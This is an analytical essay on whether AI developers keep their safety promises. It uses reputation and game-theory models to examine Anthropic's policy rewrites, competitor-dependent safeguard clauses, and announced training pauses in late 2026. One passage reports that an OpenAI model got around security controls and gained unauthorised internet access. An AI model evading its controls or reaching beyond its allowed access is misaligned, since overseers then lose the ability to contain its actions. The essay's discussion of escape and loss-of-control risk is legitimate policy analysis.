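Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that a developer is committed to its promises. An open breach reduces this to zero. A rewrite is more ambiguous, because a committed developer might also withdraw a promise that had become useless or harmful. If a committed developer would do so 30% of the time and a normal developer 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.30), or one in three. If the developer next keeps a promise that a normal one would have kept half the time, the probability returns to 50%.

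Rewriting a pledge also gives observers no clear moment to act. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to pause, so nobody can point to a dangerous model it released in violation of it. People who might have punished Anthropic together could reasonably disagree about whether it had done anything wrong. Williams and Freund changed their minds as they studied the new policy.

Anthropic's rules make its policy easy to change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. If a weaker policy took effect only after six months, rivals and customers could respond before the company gained anything. With that delay, B in the two-developer game would break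 its promise at the same time as A, and A would get 10 instead of 150.

Small lapses can also lead companies to rewrite their promises. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of safety evaluations three days past a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be a good reason. But if a company adjusts a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, an outsider who counts only breaches will miss most of what happens to it. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

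Developers should be able to change their promises, because nobody in 2023 knew which tests or safeguards a model would need three years later. Each change should be judged by its direction and timing. A developer that weakens a promise just before it becomes costly should lose more trust than one that weakens it years earlier, or one that tightens another promise of similar importance.

### Clauses about competitors

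Like Anthropic, other companies made their safeguards depend on what their competitors did. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found such provisions, explicit or implied, in the frameworks of at least six companies, including Anthropic. The table covers the other five companies' frameworks as they stood in October 2025.

| Company | How competitors affect its safeguards |
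|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
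| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Under its own conditions, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but continued to say that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations take them.

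OpenAI's reason is that once a rival has released a dangerous model, strict safeguards on its own model can do less to reduce the total risk. Anthropic argued in 2025 that lowering its own safeguards in that situation would add little risk. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitively reasonable but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to know how capable its rival's model was and how well the rival protected it, and companies struggle to measure either even for their own models. If a company overestimated the rival model's abilities or underestimated its safeguards, weaker safeguards on its own model would seem justified, and competitive pressure makes both mistakes more likely.

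The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who already has a dangerous model may gain little from a second one, though two models with different strengths could be more useful together. Bad medical advice harms more people as more people use unsafe models, whatever rivals do. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double the risk.

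Williams and colleagues also fear that standards could slip without any company making an obviously bad decision. If six companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk because it seems too small to matter, the total rises by about 34%.

### When a competitor clause supports cooperation

A clause about competitors can work as a threat. Suppose A can find out what B has done before A acts, and A will keep its promise if B has kept its own and break it otherwise. B now gets 60 by keeping its promise and 10 by breaking it, so B keeps it even if they meet only once.

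This depends on A's accuracy. If A detects 80% of breaches in time, B can expect 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 10, or 38, from breaking its promise. B will therefore keep its promise as long as A wrongly accuses it less than about 14% of the time, since each false accusation lowers an honest B's payoff by 160. If A detects only 60% of breaches in time, B can expect 66 from breaking its promise and will do so even if A never accuses it falsely. A must also want to keep its own promise, because it would still gain 90 by cheating a B that had kept its word.

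Each developer's starting point also matters. Two developers that start with strong safeguards and copy each other will keep them, while two that start with weak safeguards and wait for the other to improve will stay where they are. If one starts strong and the other weak, and each copies the other's previous move, they take turns being cheated and average 25 each. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

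In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or strong evidence that every close competitor has its risks under control. If one careless rival is close behind, neither condition is met. Even without a careless rival, the evidence may be hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals, each with a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, and can get strong evidence about each careful one half the time. The chance that it can confirm all three is (0.9 × 0.5)³, or about 9%. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but that need not include a delay. The July 2026 version still contained the appendix with these commitments.

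OpenAI's clause looks more like a usable threat, because a public announcement would give the accused rival a chance to reply and leave a record of who relaxed safeguards first. Its weakness is that OpenAI promises only to have stronger safeguards than the other developer, so if that developer has almost none, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still keep its word.

Meta's test is closer to an escape clause. If two companies each have a model that could help with the same attack, the attack might still occur even if one of the models were unavailable, so neither counts as critical. The test contains no threat, so it does not deter the other company. A court might not accept the same reasoning. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Some courts would hold each mine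 liable, even though no single mine's asbestos was necessary to cause the disease.

A promise to pause can also depend on what rivals do. A report that Fudan University summarises proposed that leading developers in several countries suspend work together, with effective verification, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world safer. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic recalls a pledge of this kind that Anthropic made in June 2026, and dismisses it as a promise that "never has to be kept" because some rival will always refuse. The critic is probably right unless outsiders can verify the other developers' conduct, in which case such a pledge would have force.

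### The restraint of late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to admit independent evaluators, and Altman made the same promise. A reputation model predicts this, because refusing would have made OpenAI stand out to recruits and officials, while agreeing required no immediate sacrifice. Keeping the promise did require sacrifices later, and both companies then gave outsiders less access than they had led people to expect.

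OpenAI gave up more when it paused training in September. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI held up training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But a company that has just lost control of a model has reason enough to stop, even if nobody else would know whether it did.

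On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, that no incident had prompted it, and that it would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

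Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. OpenAI has to give up nothing under this promise until it believes it must choose between superintelligence and human control. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

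OpenAI also agreed to publish a measure of its models' progress called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The company considers these figures commercially sensitive, and they could help rivals see how fast it is moving, so publishing them is a real but modest sacrifice. However, the figures come from OpenAI's own code, and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

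Google did not appear to slow down. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI. Lotz's report mentions no comparable training delay at Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Any of them could have delayed a run quietly, although a company that wanted credit for restraint would presumably have announced it.

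### Reputation and the other explanations

Anthropic probably did not delay only to earn its rivals' good opinion. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that holds back while another carries on gets −100, and Anthropic delayed without requiring anyone else to do the same. Its actual loss may have been smaller. In comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. Anthropic may therefore have kept its position relative to its closest rival.

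It is also hard to confirm that the delay was real. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. Archimedes, a LessWrong commenter, asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The best outside evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic filed it on 26 October and disclosed in it that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. METR's researchers inside Anthropic might be able to check the earlier plans.

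The prospectus casts some doubt on the idea that Anthropic announced the delay to sell shares, because it listed the delay as a risk to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. The shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and Amodei's essay came 11 days later. A listed company still benefits from a high share price. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may explain little of the rise.

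If investors do reward such announcements, observers learn less about Anthropic's motives from the delay. Suppose observers initially think there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is committed to safety, and that a committed company would delay 90% of the time. If a normal company would delay only 10% of the time, the delay raises their estimate to 90%. If a higher share price would lead a normal company to delay 60% of the time, their estimate rises only to 60%.

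Security is a strong alternative explanation, because stolen weights would give a rival the product Anthropic had paid to develop. Liability explains some of the other acts better. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a risk and then weakens its safeguards can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. That gives Anthropic a reason to hold back public releases, but less reason to delay training a model that nobody outside the company can use.

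The companies may also be preparing for new laws. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to change and that calls for restrictions were growing. Anthropic now waits 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90. A company that expects such a law gives up little by acting early, and may gain influence over its terms. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, a critic quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that such rules would let the leading companies shut out competitors.

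These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Reputation with staff, customers or the public | Anthropic is less careful in work that outsiders cannot see |
| Reciprocity between rivals | Anthropic shortens its delay if Google pulls ahead, or extends it if Google also waits |
| Security | Training starts once the weights are secure, even if alignment work is unfinished |
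| Liability | Caution about public releases, but little about internal use |
| Expected law | The waiting period disappears if Congress rejects the bill |
| Share price | Restraint ends once investors stop rewarding it |
| Sincere concern | Anthropic accepts further delays that are costly, private and unmatched |

The first test would come in January. If Anthropic started on schedule with the promised improvements in place, that would fit almost every explanation. A second delay, while Google moved ahead and the share price fell, would be much better evidence of sincere concern. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If that account is accurate, it is also evidence of sincere concern, though he gave it months after the fact.

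### Whether a decisive lead would be a last encounter

Even a long record of restraint might not predict what a developer would do with a decisive lead in automated AI research. A LessWrong commenter called Afterimage does not expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence is at most a few months away, because doing so earlier would lose trust for very little gain. A normal developer in the reputation models behaves the same way. On this view, a company that intended to cheat at the end would also behave well in 2026.

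A lead might not end the game. The leading American companies are usually within months of each other, and Amodei thinks Chinese models are seldom more than a year behind them. If rivals can automate their own research soon after the leader does, the leader will have to deal with them again. It will also still depend on staff, chip suppliers and a government, any of which could act against it. In People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman reject the idea of a race with a "sole winner", but that describes the future they want and does not show that a single winner is impossible.

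A lead can also make a promise easier to keep. Suppose a developer is about to win a prize worth 900, has promised to wait six weeks for safety work, and discounts later payoffs at a yearly rate of 0.1. If it still wins after waiting, it loses only about 10 from the delay. Each percentage point that waiting adds to the chance of a rival winning increases the expected loss by about 9. The temptation to cheat therefore exceeds the usual 90 only if waiting raises that chance by more than about nine percentage points. A developer six months ahead could probably wait six weeks and still win, while one only six weeks ahead might lose the whole prize.

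In its policy, Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it comes to believe that the lead is no longer significant. But Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is, and it does so when rivals may be least able to punish it for misstating that lead.

Sincerity may not help as much as one would hope. RogerDearnaley imagines a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if someone else does. By that developer's own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz, on thezvi, sees no explanation of how the company would discover this in time. A company that cares deeply about safety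 can still break a promise to pause because it trusts itself more than its rivals, whereas the commitment type in the reputation models keeps its promises even then.

A mandatory wait between training a model and using it to build the next would make a decisive lead less like a last encounter. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. This would give evaluators and officials time to examine the model and intervene before the lead grew. Anthropic's own wait of 14 days gives outsiders much less time, and the company alone decides which work is exempt as safety research.
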